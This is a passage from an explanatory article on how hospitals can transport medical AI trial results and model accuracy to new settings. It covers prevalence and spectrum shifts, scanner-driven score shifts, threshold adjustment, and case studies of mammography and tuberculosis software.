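A square at "image" is harder to deal with. It affects the recall decision through the image, not through density, so sorting women by density does not block its influence. The hospital could sort by the image instead, since it exists before anyone reads it, but the same pale patch could be a tumour on one device and normal tissue on another. Women with identical images from different devices may therefore differ in whether they have cancer, so the hospital would also need to know how each device turns a breast into an image.

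When the square is at "recall decision", the difference arises only after someone uses the tool. Pearl and Bareinboim have a formula for some cases of this kind. It weights by how often each intermediate result follows the treatment in the target. The hospital can observe this frequency only if some of its staff already use the tool. Otherwise, it would have to assume a value.

*Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (Ross, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in treating opioid addiction. In their trial, 72% of patients assigned to one drug and 94% of those assigned to another started treatment, compared with 47% and 73% in a different trial. Payments and frequent appointments had probably helped patients start treatment. Nobody knew how many would start in ordinary care, so the researchers multiplied the trial's starting rates by an assumed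 factor and examined how the predicted relapse rate changed.

A screening programme could treat its radiologists' responses in the same way. In the first section's invented trial hospital, radiologists found ten extra cancers per 10,000 women with the tool. If radiologists elsewhere acted on the tool's additional flags 40% to 100% as often as those in the trial, and everything else were equal, the gain would be four to ten cancers per 10,000. The ordinary transport formula in effect assumes 100%.

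### Estimating the effect from patient records

Analysts can recalculate the effect for two density groups with arithmetic alone. With a dozen characteristics, many combinations occur in only a few patients, so analysts have to use statistical models. Dahabreh and colleagues describe two main approaches.

In *outcome modelling*, the analyst uses the trial data to build two models, one predicting a patient's outcome with the tool and the other without it. The analyst then applies both models to every patient in the target sample and averages the differences between the two predictions. This fails if the models are poor descriptions of how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes.

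In *weighting*, the analyst makes the trial resemble the target by counting some participants more than others. Suppose each setting has 1,000 women, with 300 high-density women in the trial and 600 in the target. Each high-density woman in the trial counts as 600/300 = 2 women, and each low-density woman as 400/700 = 0.57. The weighted trial has the target's mix, and its average effect is 1.4. With many characteristics, a model has to estimate the weights, and they can become very large for types of participant that were rare in the trial. No weight can be calculated for a scanner that the trial never used, because that would require dividing by zero.

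Large weights make the estimate depend on a few people. In Dahabreh and colleagues' simulations with strong selection into the trial, the better of two weighting methods had 15 to 29 times the variance of outcome modelling. A *doubly robust* method combines both approaches and, given enough data, is correct if either the weighting model or the outcome model is correct. Its variance was only about two to four times that of outcome modelling. It is therefore a reasonable default, though no version can correct for an unmeasured effect modifier.

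The tutorial applies the methods to an American trial of coronary artery surgery, in which 780 eligible patients agreed to randomization and 1,319 declined. In the trial, surgery lowered ten-year mortality by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 8.7 to an increase of 2.7. For those who declined, the methods predicted reductions between 1.3 and 1.9 points, with similarly wide intervals. This was an easy case because the two groups were similar.

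The correction can matter more in other cases. *Extending Inferences from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that compared 30 months of treatment with two anti-clotting drugs against 12 months in patients who had received a stent. The longer course reduced clots in the stent by 1.01 percentage points and increased serious bleeding by 0.89 points. Researchers then weighted the trial to match 568,540 patients in a national registry, who were older and sicker and more of whom had newer stents. The reduction in clots shrank to 0.40 points and the increase in bleeding grew to 1.15. Both new estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect, but the trial average made the longer course look better than this evidence supports.

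### Differences and ratios

The formula so far assumes that the absolute effect within each type is the same in both settings. Many epidemiologists expect the relative effect to be more stable. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson, 2022) shows that the two assumptions are usually incompatible.

For one type of patient, let u be the outcome rate without the tool in the trial and v the rate without it in the target population. If the tool multiplies both rates by r, the absolute effects are u(r − 1) and v(r − 1). These are equal only if the tool has no effect (r = 1) or the rates without it are the same (u = v). A hospital can check whether u = v by comparing its current outcome rate for these patients with the rate among similar patients in the trial's control group. If the rates match, the hospital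 will get the same result whether it assumes that the relative effect or the absolute effect carries over from the trial.

If they do not match, the choice can matter a lot. In the first section's example, radiologists at the trial hospital found 70 of 100 cancers without the tool and 80 with it. Radiologists at another hospital found 88 without it.

| What the hospital assumes is the same as in the trial | Predicted cancers found with the tool |
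|---|---|
| The number of extra cancers found (10) | 98 |
| The ratio of cancers found (80/70) | 100.6 |
| The ratio of cancers missed (20/30) | 92 |

The correct answer in the example was 89. One prediction exceeds the number of cancers that exist. Two analysts who both assume stable ratios would also disagree if one counted cancers found and the other counted cancers missed. There is no general reason to prefer either scale, and Dahabreh and colleagues recommend considering both assumptions case by case. For a tool that catches cancers that people miss, it would be better to find out how many cancers the radiologists miss and how many of those the software flags.

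### When the same software is a different treatment

A 100-milligram tablet contains the same amount of drug in every hospital. It is less clear what counts as the same dose of image-reading software, because the same program with the same threshold flags different women when a scanner shifts the scores.

If the treatment is defined as the program, the scanner is an effect modifier, and a new scanner violates overlap. If the treatment is defined as the whole process from imaging the breast to producing a score, a new scanner creates a different version of the treatment, and the same-treatment assumption fails. Under either definition, the trial provides no effect for the program with the new scanner unless evidence shows that changing the scanner does not matter.

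*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested. On this view, replacing the clinicians or the workflow also changes the treatment, and only knowledge of the field can justify treating the new combination as equivalent.

Research on software updates suggests a more precise test of whether old trial results still apply. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing data from a trial of an old model to evaluate a new one. If both models flag a patient, and a flag leads to the same care, the old trial already provides outcomes for such patients. Researchers need to recruit new participants mainly for cases where the models disagree. On 130,712 mammograms,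 an earlier model also flagged 46.6% of the examinations that a newer model ranked in its top 5%. In simulated screening trials, reusing data reduced the number of new participants by nearly half.

By this standard, two programs can count as the same treatment for a given woman, and a program can become a different treatment when it is used with another scanner. The proposal's checklist therefore requires both trials to measure the models' shared inputs identically and lists image acquisition settings among the records to check. It also requires clinicians to follow the recommendations in both trials.

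The same flag may have different effects when it comes from different models, because clinicians may trust an accurate model more than one that often raises false alarms. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) allows for this possibility. It assumes that, for a given patient and flag, better model performance never makes the outcome worse, and that a patient without a flag receives the same care as she would without any model. Under these assumptions, researchers can use an earlier trial to bound the effect of a model it did not test.

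Those limits can be very wide. If a hospital lowers the alert threshold, it will flag patients whose scores were too low to trigger an alert in the trial, so the trial provides no data on how alerts affect them. Raising the threshold avoids this problem because the trial includes flagged patients like those who would still receive alerts and unflagged patients like those who no longer would. Chen and Oberst also simulate a case in which the more accurate of two new models leads to lower survival, because many of its alerts are for obviously ill patients whom doctors are already watching, while the less accurate model flags patients who gain more from an alert.

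### Has anyone transported an AI trial's effect?

A limited search of preprints from mid-2024 to October 2026 found no study that formally transported the effect of an AI trial to a new hospital. The search did not cover medical journals, so such a study may exist. Work by Nercessian and colleagues and by Chen and Oberst comes close, but it deals with new models for much the same patients, and both groups test their methods in simulations. A review by Wang and colleagues, based on a January 2024 search, includes 15 papers that transported trial results. The topics it lists range from heart failure to hip fracture and include no AI tool.

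Other methods transport a model's accuracy rather than a trial effect. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows how to estimate a model's average error in a target population when the inputs there are known but the outcomes are not. For example, if a model errs on 2% of low-density cases and 6% of high-density cases, its error rate is 3.2% where 30% of cases are high-density and 4.4% where 60% are. The method requires the two populations' inputs to overlap and the relation between inputs and outcomes to be the same in both. When the input is an image, a new scanner can violate both requirements.

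Even where the transport formula applies, an estimate based on MASAI would be imprecise. The investigators could use results by age to try to predict the effect for a Swedish hospital with the same device and similar radiologists but older women. But the trial recorded only 175 interval cancers across both arms, and splitting them by age leaves few in each age group.

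## What happens when the patients differ?

A hospital can correct for a difference in how common a disease is without splitting a trial into subgroups. For example, health services use the same software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in very different groups of people. Some clinics use it for *triage*, to decide which patients with a cough or other symptoms need a laboratory test. Other programmes use it for *screening*, and X-ray people whether or not they feel ill. The World Health Organization expects 10–20% of people in triage to have tuberculosis, but typically fewer than 5% in screening, according to the *Summary of the evidence and rationale* in its screening guideline.

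In a pure *prevalence shift*, the share of ill people changes, but ill people and healthy people each look as they did before.

### The same flag in two clinics

Suppose the software has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity everywhere. In a triage clinic, 10% of people have tuberculosis, compared with 1% in a screening programme.

| Per 10,000 people | Triage clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
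| Ill people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ill people the software flags | 800 | 80 |
| Healthy people the software flags | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 64% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged people who are ill | 2.3% | 0.2% |

A flag is right about two times in three in the triage clinic and one time in seven in the screening programme, although the software errs at the same rates in both. *Bayes' rule* gives these percentages directly. If π is the prevalence, then

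share of flagged people who are ill = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Doctors call the share of flagged patients who have the condition the *positive predictive value*. A hospital that copies this figure from a trial without checking the prevalence among its own patients can badly misjudge how likely a flagged patient is to have the condition.

The trial effect changes too. Suppose a trial in the triage clinic showed that staff with the software found 10 more cases per 1,000 people. If staff in the screening programme responded to flags in the same way, they would find about one more per 1,000, because there are a tenth as many cases to find. They would still have about as many false alarms, and would run seven laboratory tests for every ill person flagged, instead of 1.6.

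### Correcting a predicted risk

Some models give each patient a percentage risk, which a hospital can also correct. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 50% risk has odds of 1 and a 10% risk has odds of 1/9. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill given her image equal the odds before anyone saw the image, multiplied by how many times more common such an image is among ill people than among healthy people.

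A prevalence shift alters only the odds before anyone looked. If the prevalence was π where the developers fitted the model and is π′ in the target setting, then

corrected odds = predicted odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

If a model fitted at 10% prevalence assigns a patient a 50% risk, her predicted odds are 1. At 1% prevalence, the prior odds are 1/99 instead of 1/9, or eleven times lower, so her corrected odds are 1/11 and her risk is 1/12, or about 8%.

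The correction never changes the order of two patients' predicted risks, so it improves calibration but leaves discrimination the same. It does change which patients a clinic should act on. At 1% prevalence, a clinic that tests everyone with at least a 10% risk would need to test only patients whose uncorrected prediction is at least 55%.

All this assumes that the model was originally well calibrated and that someone knows π. Developers often fit models to data sets with a far higher proportion of ill people than any clinic sees, in which case π is the prevalence in the data set.

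### Estimating prevalence from the flags

A hospital may not know its own prevalence either. It can estimate it from how often the software flags people, without knowing anything about how the software works. The flags come from ill people whom it catches and healthy people whom it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × π′ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π′)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π′ = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

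where the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. If the software flags 8% of people at a new clinic, the estimate is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 4%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed this approach for modern machine learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* and called it black-box shift estimation. They acknowledge that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator since the 1960s. In their opening example, a model is fitted to a year of chest X-rays, 0.1% of which showed pneumonia. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. They suspect that the true January figure is above 5%. If the model catches only 60% of pneumonias, it must have been flagging about 0.04% of healthy patients to reach 0.1% overall, and the formula then gives a January prevalence of about 8.3%.

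With several possible diagnoses, the single equation becomes a set of equations, one for each answer the model can give. To solve them, the analyst needs a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true diagnosis. The table must be invertible, which roughly means that the model gives a different mix of answers for each diagnosis. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate then approaches the truth as the samples grow, even if the model is biased or uncalibrated, though a poor model makes the estimate noisier. For a yes-or-no tool, the method fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the tool then flags ill and healthy people equally often.

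The prevalence estimate can be very noisy. With a flag rate of 8% among 1,000 people, the 95% interval for the prevalence runs from roughly 2% to 6%, even if the analyst knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. Errors in the specificity distort the estimate more. If the specificity is really 92% at the new clinic, false alarms alone account for the 8%, and the clinic may have no tuberculosis at all.

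Lipton and colleagues assume that images of patients with the same diagnosis have the same distribution in both settings. They write this as p(x|y) = q(x|y), where x is the image, y the diagnosis, and p and q the two settings. If this holds, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because the software's answer depends on the diagnosis only through the image. They consider the assumption strong but reasonable in many medical cases, because diseases cause symptoms and an outbreak need not change what pneumonia looks like.

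### When ill people look different

Tuberculosis looks different in different groups, and so do people without it. This is partly why WHO separates triage from screening in its guideline. Tuberculosis tends to be at an earlier stage in people being screened, so WHO warns that the software may not reach the same sensitivity and specificity in screening, or may reach them only at a different threshold.

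Sensitivity is an average over people who have the disease. If the software flags 65% of early cases and 95% of advanced ones, its sensitivity is 80% in a trial with equal numbers of each. Specificity is likewise an average over people without the disease. If the software correctly clears 98% of those with clear lungs and 80% of those with some other lung disease, and one in six of them in the trial has such a disease, its specificity is 95%.

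Suppose a clinic screens former miners. Four in five of its tuberculosis cases are early, so sensitivity falls to 71%. Half of the healthy miners have lungs scarred by dust, so specificity falls to 89%. If 4% of the miners have tuberculosis, the software flags 284 ill people and 1,056 healthy ones per 10,000 screened, a flag rate of 13.4%. Using the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the clinic would estimate a prevalence of 11.2%, nearly three times the true figure. It would also conclude that 67% of the people flagged are ill, when only 21% are.

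Medical researchers call such changes *spectrum effects*. A hospital can correct for some of them with the transport formula, by sorting people into types and averaging the trial's results for each type, weighted by that type's share of its own patients. The miners' clinic can arrive at 89% by counting its patients with scarred lungs, without knowing which properties of an image the software uses. This works only if the trial reported separately on people with lung disease, and if dust scars affect the software as the other lung diseases in the trial did. Adjusting the sensitivity is harder, because the clinic cannot count its early and advanced cases before it has diagnosed them.

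Published results suggest that a model's specificity can fall sharply in different patients while its sensitivity barely changes. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six models that researchers had tested both on familiar data and on data from elsewhere. One detects neck fractures on CT scans. Among older trauma patients, its sensitivity was 86%, compared with 85% originally, but its specificity was 70%, down from 94%. The study had only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, too few for a precise figure but enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for so large a fall. The reviewers mention age-related changes in anatomy and poorer scans as possible causes, but the study did not separate them.

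A hospital that relied on flag rates would mistake this drop in specificity for a rise in neck fractures. The model would flag 30% of its older patients even if none had a fracture, and the formula with the original figures would then put the prevalence at 30%.

Specificity can also rise for one model and fall for another when the population changes. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) showed 3,888 brain MRI slices to eight general or medical chat models that accept images, and asked whether each slice contained a tumour or gross abnormality. One model correctly answered no for 61.5% of the lesion-free slices from patients treated for a brain tumour and 95.7% of the slices from healthy volunteers. Another did so for 47.3% of the patients' lesion-free slices and 27.4% of the volunteers' slices. Image processing probably contributed to these differences,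 because the skull had been digitally removed from the patients' images but not from the volunteers'. None of the eight models was accurate enough for clinical use, so purpose-built tools may behave better.

The same experiment is also evidence against relying on the model to warn users about unfamiliar patients. The models found large lesions more often than small ones, in some cases nearly twice as often, yet their stated confidence hardly changed with lesion size. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also point out that a test on healthy people alone would favour the models that miss the most tumours. One model cleared 95.7% of the healthy volunteers' slices but missed more than half of the lesions.

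### Setting thresholds for tuberculosis software

WHO recommends tuberculosis software as a substitute for human readers of chest X-rays in people aged 15 and over. It based this on three independent evaluations of three programs, with each program's threshold set to catch 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases. Accuracy varied between settings for both the programs and human readers, and the two ranges overlapped heavily, so WHO judged the software accurate enough. But methodological problems prevented WHO from pooling the results into a single figure that another country could use.

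It therefore advises each programme to set its own threshold. The procedure is in WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, whose title uses "calibration" to mean threshold adjustment. Staff collect X-rays and laboratory results from local people, and an online tool calculates the sensitivity and specificity at each possible threshold, along with the missed cases, unnecessary tests and cost. The procedure doesn't require staff to know what the software responds to in an image.

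This advice is weaker evidence of differences between populations than it may seem, because two programmes in which the software performed identically could still sensibly choose different thresholds if one could afford more laboratory tests. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against the disease, makes the more direct claim that every product performs differently in groups such as older people and people with HIV, depending on the data behind it. It adds that a score of 30 from one product does not mean the same likelihood of tuberculosis as a score of 30 from another, so a hospital cannot put such scores directly into the prior-odds correction.

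A full threshold study takes time and money, so researchers have looked for cheaper alternatives. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, 2024) proposes using data from surveys that measure how common tuberculosis is in a population. These data suit community screening better than triage, because people who seek care are not a random sample. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified procedure developed within a screening project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, and examines whether it was feasible and acceptable there. The Stop TB Partnership lists four strategies, from "set and forget" through repeated adjustment to the full study in WHO's toolkit.

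A new threshold cannot undo every effect of case mix. The miners' clinic could raise its threshold until specificity was back at 95%, but it would then detect fewer than the 71% of cases it detects now. No threshold can separate early tuberculosis from dust scars if the two produce similar scores.

The mix of patients can also change after a programme has chosen its threshold. WHO advises staff to keep comparing the software with human readers and laboratory results, and to track the share of images it marks as abnormal. The laboratory results matter most, because a rise in that share could mean either more tuberculosis or more scarred lungs.

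### A liver-cancer model abroad

LIRIC (Liver Cancer Risk Computation) uses health records instead of images to predict whether a person over 40 will develop hepatocellular carcinoma, the main form of liver cancer, within three years. Doctors usually offer regular liver scans only to people with cirrhosis, and LIRIC is meant to find others at high risk. Researchers from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, MIT and TriNetX, a company that runs a network of hospital records, published the international test in *JHEP Reports*. TriNetX's *Your Clinical AI Works in the U.S.* summarizes the results and concludes that models need local data from a network like the company's. TriNetX has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

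The American results show how much a positive predictive value depends on prevalence. At one threshold, LIRIC had a sensitivity of 48.2% and a specificity of 96.8%. The American data contained 46,679 people with the cancer and 1,128,202 without, a prevalence of about 4%. At that prevalence, 38% of the people the model flagged would develop the cancer. TriNetX gives the positive predictive value as 1.44%, so doctors would have to examine about 70 flagged people to find one cancer. That value corresponds to a prevalence of roughly one in 1,000, which is more realistic for the general population.

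*LIRIC predicts Hepatocellular Carcinoma risk in the diverse U.S. population*, an earlier preprint by Jia, Gu and colleagues, reported that the model's discrimination was 0.93 in the United States and held up in American regions the researchers had left out. Discrimination fell to 0.84 when they applied the model unchanged to records from 29 healthcare organizations in Brazil, Colombia, Georgia, India and Taiwan, which covered more than a million people and 5,992 cancers. Out of 100 pairs of one person who later developed the cancer and one who did not, the model now ranked 16 the wrong way round instead of seven.

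A difference in prevalence cannot explain this, since a pure prevalence shift leaves discrimination unchanged. The people with cancer, the people without it, or the records of either must have been different. More training on the foreign records raised discrimination to 0.92, and models built only from those records reached 0.94. No model should have done so well if the foreign cancers were just harder to predict. It seems more likely that the same entries in a record indicate different risks in different places. But a locally built model could also identify which hospitals treat many liver cancers and rank their patients higher, without capturing much about liver disease itself.

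According to TriNetX, the drop may have several causes, including differences in the causes of liver disease, documentation habits and routes through care, but the results do not show how much each contributed. Documentation is a plausible cause. Jia and colleagues report that one of LIRIC's 46 inputs is how often a person sees a doctor. Frequent visits may indicate illness where care is easy to get, but where it is hard to get, they may mostly indicate that a person has money or insurance.

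Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, describe this problem in general terms. Every entry in a health record exists because somebody decided to collect it, and those decisions vary with training, policy and insurance. The researchers built models on intensive-care patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions. Models that ignored the timing of tests and which tests were missing did worse than one that explicitly modelled this pattern, although one might expect ignoring it to help a model transfer. Weekday and weekend admissions are much more alike than admissions in Boston and São Paulo, so this is only modest evidence about transport between countries.

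LIRIC also raises a problem for the prior-odds correction. The shadow on an X-ray is an effect of a tumour, but hepatitis is a cause of liver cancer. Suppose that people with hepatitis have a 5% risk of the cancer and everyone else has a 0.5% risk. In a region where 20% of people have hepatitis, 1.4% will develop the cancer, and in a region where 40% have it, 2.3% will. A model that predicts 5% and 0.5% is right in both regions. Applying the correction for the second region's higher cancer rate would raise the 5% prediction to 8% and make the model worse.

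Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that some inputs become more or less common but people with the same inputs have the same risk as before. LIRIC's inputs include both causes of cancer, such as hepatitis, and possible early effects, such as abnormal blood tests, so neither assumption fits it fully. Retraining avoids choosing between them, but it requires thousands of local patients with known outcomes.

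### What a hospital can correct without knowing the features

| How the patients differ | What the hospital can do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is more or less common | Estimate prevalence from the flags and correct the predicted risks | Ill and healthy people each look as they did in the trial |
| A different mix of types that staff can record, such as people with other lung disease | Average the trial's sensitivity and specificity for each type, using local proportions | People of each type look the same in both places, and the trial reported on every type |
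| A risk factor is more or less common, and the model predicts disease from its causes | Leave the predicted risks alone | People with the same inputs have the same risk in both places |
| An illness or a habit of record-keeping that the trial did not cover | Measure performance on local patients with confirmed diagnoses | The patients in the sample represent the hospital's own |

None of these steps requires a list of the features the model uses, but choosing between them takes some medical knowledge, including whether the inputs are mainly causes or effects of the disease. A rise in prevalence requires a correction in the first row but not in the third, and the hospital cannot tell from prevalence alone which row applies.

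If a tool produces a range of scores, a hospital can partly test the assumption in the first row by estimating prevalence at several thresholds. The estimates should match if the assumption holds. The miners' clinic estimated 11.2% at its usual threshold. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the trial's sensitivity was 60% and its specificity 99%, and that the software flags 4% of the miners. The estimate is then (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.59, or about 5%. With a large enough sample, this disagreement shows that something other than prevalence has changed. Agreement would be less conclusive, because if the software scored dust scars exactly as it scores tuberculosis, the estimates would match at every threshold while counting scarred lungs as tuberculosis. The clinic would need to test some sputum in a laboratory to find the error.

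## What happens when the scanner or its software differs?

Software may also start flagging more people because the clinic has replaced or upgraded its X-ray machine. An *acquisition shift* is a change in the recorded data caused by a different device, its software or the way staff take the measurements. Unlike a pure prevalence shift, it can change the data recorded from both ill and healthy people even though the people themselves have not changed.

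### From breast to pixels

A mammography device sends X-rays through the compressed breast, and a detector records how much gets through at each point. A higher exposure gives a stronger signal relative to random noise, so the image is less grainy. Noise and sharpness also depend on the design and age of the detector, and on whether the device has a grid that filters out scattered X-rays.

The X-ray device's software then processes the recording to suit the human eye, and may reduce noise, sharpen edges and adjust contrast. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies design their products for these processed images, largely because hospitals rarely keep the raw ones for long. The AI program therefore depends on that software, which the device's manufacturer can change at any time.

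Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. The systems covered seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. The X-ray dose on Siemens systems ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. One screening unit had processing settings that no other Siemens system in the audit shared. The 116 Senographe Pristina systems, the model used in the MASAI trial, had four software versions and three contrast settings among them. A hospital with the same model as Malmö may therefore still produce different images.

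Radiologists may hardly notice such differences. They look for shapes and patterns, and can allow for an image that is a little sharper or paler than usual. A neural network applies fixed arithmetic to the pixel values, so a tiny change repeated across the whole image can add up. If a simple program summed scores from 10,000 small patches, an upgrade that raised each score by 0.001 would raise the total by 10. Real networks are more complicated, and developers can train them to ignore some changes, but these may not be the same ones radiologists ignore.

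Some evidence suggests that radiologists and AI models are sensitive to different image acquisition settings. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 28,278 mammograms, 324 of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The researchers ran the 11 best models from an open competition and also combined them into one. The combined model's specificity fell by 4.5% for each standard-deviation increase in exposure, while the radiologists' specificity showed no clear change. Stronger breast compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3% but had no clear effect on the model. However, a device sets its exposure partly according to the thickness and density of the breast, so the exposure result may reflect differences between women. The researchers adjusted for several clinical factors, which reduces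 this problem but may not remove it.

### Shifted scores and lost discrimination

A new device can worsen a model's performance in two ways, and only one is easy to fix. The table shows invented scores on two other scanners for the five women from the first section, two with cancer and three without.

| | Trial scanner | Scanner B | Scanner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with cancer | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
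| Woman with cancer | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Healthy woman | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Healthy woman | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Healthy woman | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

On the trial scanner, a threshold of 5 flags both women with cancer and one healthy woman. Scanner B halves every score, so the same threshold flags nobody, but lowering it to 2.5 flags the same three women as before. In general, if the new device turns each score s into g(s), and g always rises with s, then patients keep their order. Changing the threshold from t to g(t), which is called *threshold adjustment*, then flags the same patients as on the old device.

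On scanner C, one healthy woman's score has gone up relative to the others. A threshold of 2.5 now flags two healthy women as well as both cancers. Clearing the extra woman would require a threshold above 4, which would miss a cancer. No threshold restores the old result, because the scores now rank the women less accurately. The hospital would have to retrain the model, change how the scanner produces images or stop using the model with that scanner.

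*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* describes a real case similar to scanner B. Discrimination was 0.93 on images from Siemens devices and 0.92 on those from a second manufacturer. At a common threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on the Siemens images and 81.8% on the others, and specificity was 86.4% and 89.7% respectively. The second manufacturer's images tended to get lower scores, which led to more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. A lower threshold for those images should remove most of the difference in sensitivity and specificity. The confidence interval for the difference in discrimination runs from −0.05 to 0.07, so a modest loss of discrimination is also possible.

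Developers can also convert the scores themselves to a common scale. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* describes models that estimate how much of the breast is dense tissue, one for each manufacturer's images. The researchers calculated the slope and intercept of the line relating each model's output to a standard density measurement, and warned that applying the same thresholds to the raw outputs could give inconsistent results. Conversion is easier for density than for a cancer score, because every image can have a reference density measurement, while fewer than one in 100 women at a typical screening round have a cancer to check the score against.

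### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, breast-screening software from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 stored examinations from the regional screening service. The examinations were done between April 2016 and March 2019 on five machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron had fixed a threshold of 0.1117 in advance. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

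Mia's discrimination was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the main problem was the threshold. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from several manufacturers' scanners, including an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. The researchers gave Kheiron part of the data, and the company set a new threshold of 0.2938.

The new threshold revealed a second problem. On four of the machines, the share of women Mia would have recalled jumped, although Mia itself had not changed. The image files showed that the jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

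The four upgrades took place at different times, so a change in the region's patients is an unlikely explanation. After the upgrades, the first human reader's sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9% and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. Mackenzie and colleagues, apparently referring to the same upgrade, write that it altered the sharpness of the images but was "hardly visible to the human eye".

Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The researchers tested the thresholds on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them.

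| | Original threshold | Threshold for each software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

Adjusting the threshold removed about 16,000 false alarms but missed 21 of the 298 cancers that Mia had flagged. For most purposes this is a very good tradeoff, and it didn't require knowing which property of the images had raised the scores. But the 13.0% recall rate is still well above the 9% that British screening standards allow for double reading, and the researchers concluded that Mia would work best alongside human readers. The discrimination of 0.95 also combines images from before and after the upgrade, so it could hide some loss of discrimination after the upgrade.

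Setting the second threshold was also difficult because so few women had received a cancer diagnosis after the upgrade. Kheiron needed 35 extra cancer cases from one machine to make the threshold less sensitive to chance. A screening service with a newly upgraded machine would have to wait for such cases to accumulate, and in the meantime Mia would raise two or three times as many flags.

### Older and newer machines in England

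The same newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, also caused problems for a Google program. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Google Research, tested the program on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five National Health Service screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. It would have recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% for the older Lorad Selenia. Otherwise, it performed similarly on Hologic, Siemens and GE devices.

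Two separately developed programs both flagged too many examinations from this scanner model, which suggests that something about its images was responsible. However, Kelly and colleagues did not image the same women on both machines, and only 4,692 examinations came from the newer one.

They also ran the program live at 12 London sites from November 2023 to February 2024, without showing its results to the radiologists. At first they used thresholds based on the historical data, which came mainly from 2016. After about two weeks, the program's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They then moved to stricter thresholds, and the program's recall rate over the remaining weeks was 6.7% and 10%, while the first reader recalled 4.7% at both services. They had aimed to keep the program within two percentage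 points of the first reader. It met this target at the first service, but at the second it was 5.3 points higher than the reader.

Discrimination was 0.98 in both the historical and the live data, as expected if the scores had mainly shifted. The live figure rests on only 73 cancers, all found at screening, so a cancer that both the program and the radiologists missed could not count against the program.

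Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to the long gap between the two sets of data. Screening services had installed newer machines in the meantime, but the human readers' specificity had also risen, and cancer was more common in the weeks after the threshold change than before it, so the live results do not isolate the effect of the equipment. They expect threshold adjustment to be enough for moderate changes, but think a substantial change in how machines acquire images might require retraining the model.

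### Three devices in one Swiss programme

Hospitals in the same screening programme often use different devices. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, studied 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023 at six screening sites in the canton of St. Gallen. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100. For each of the three devices, and for all three together, they found the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

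| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers, including those diagnosed within a year | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
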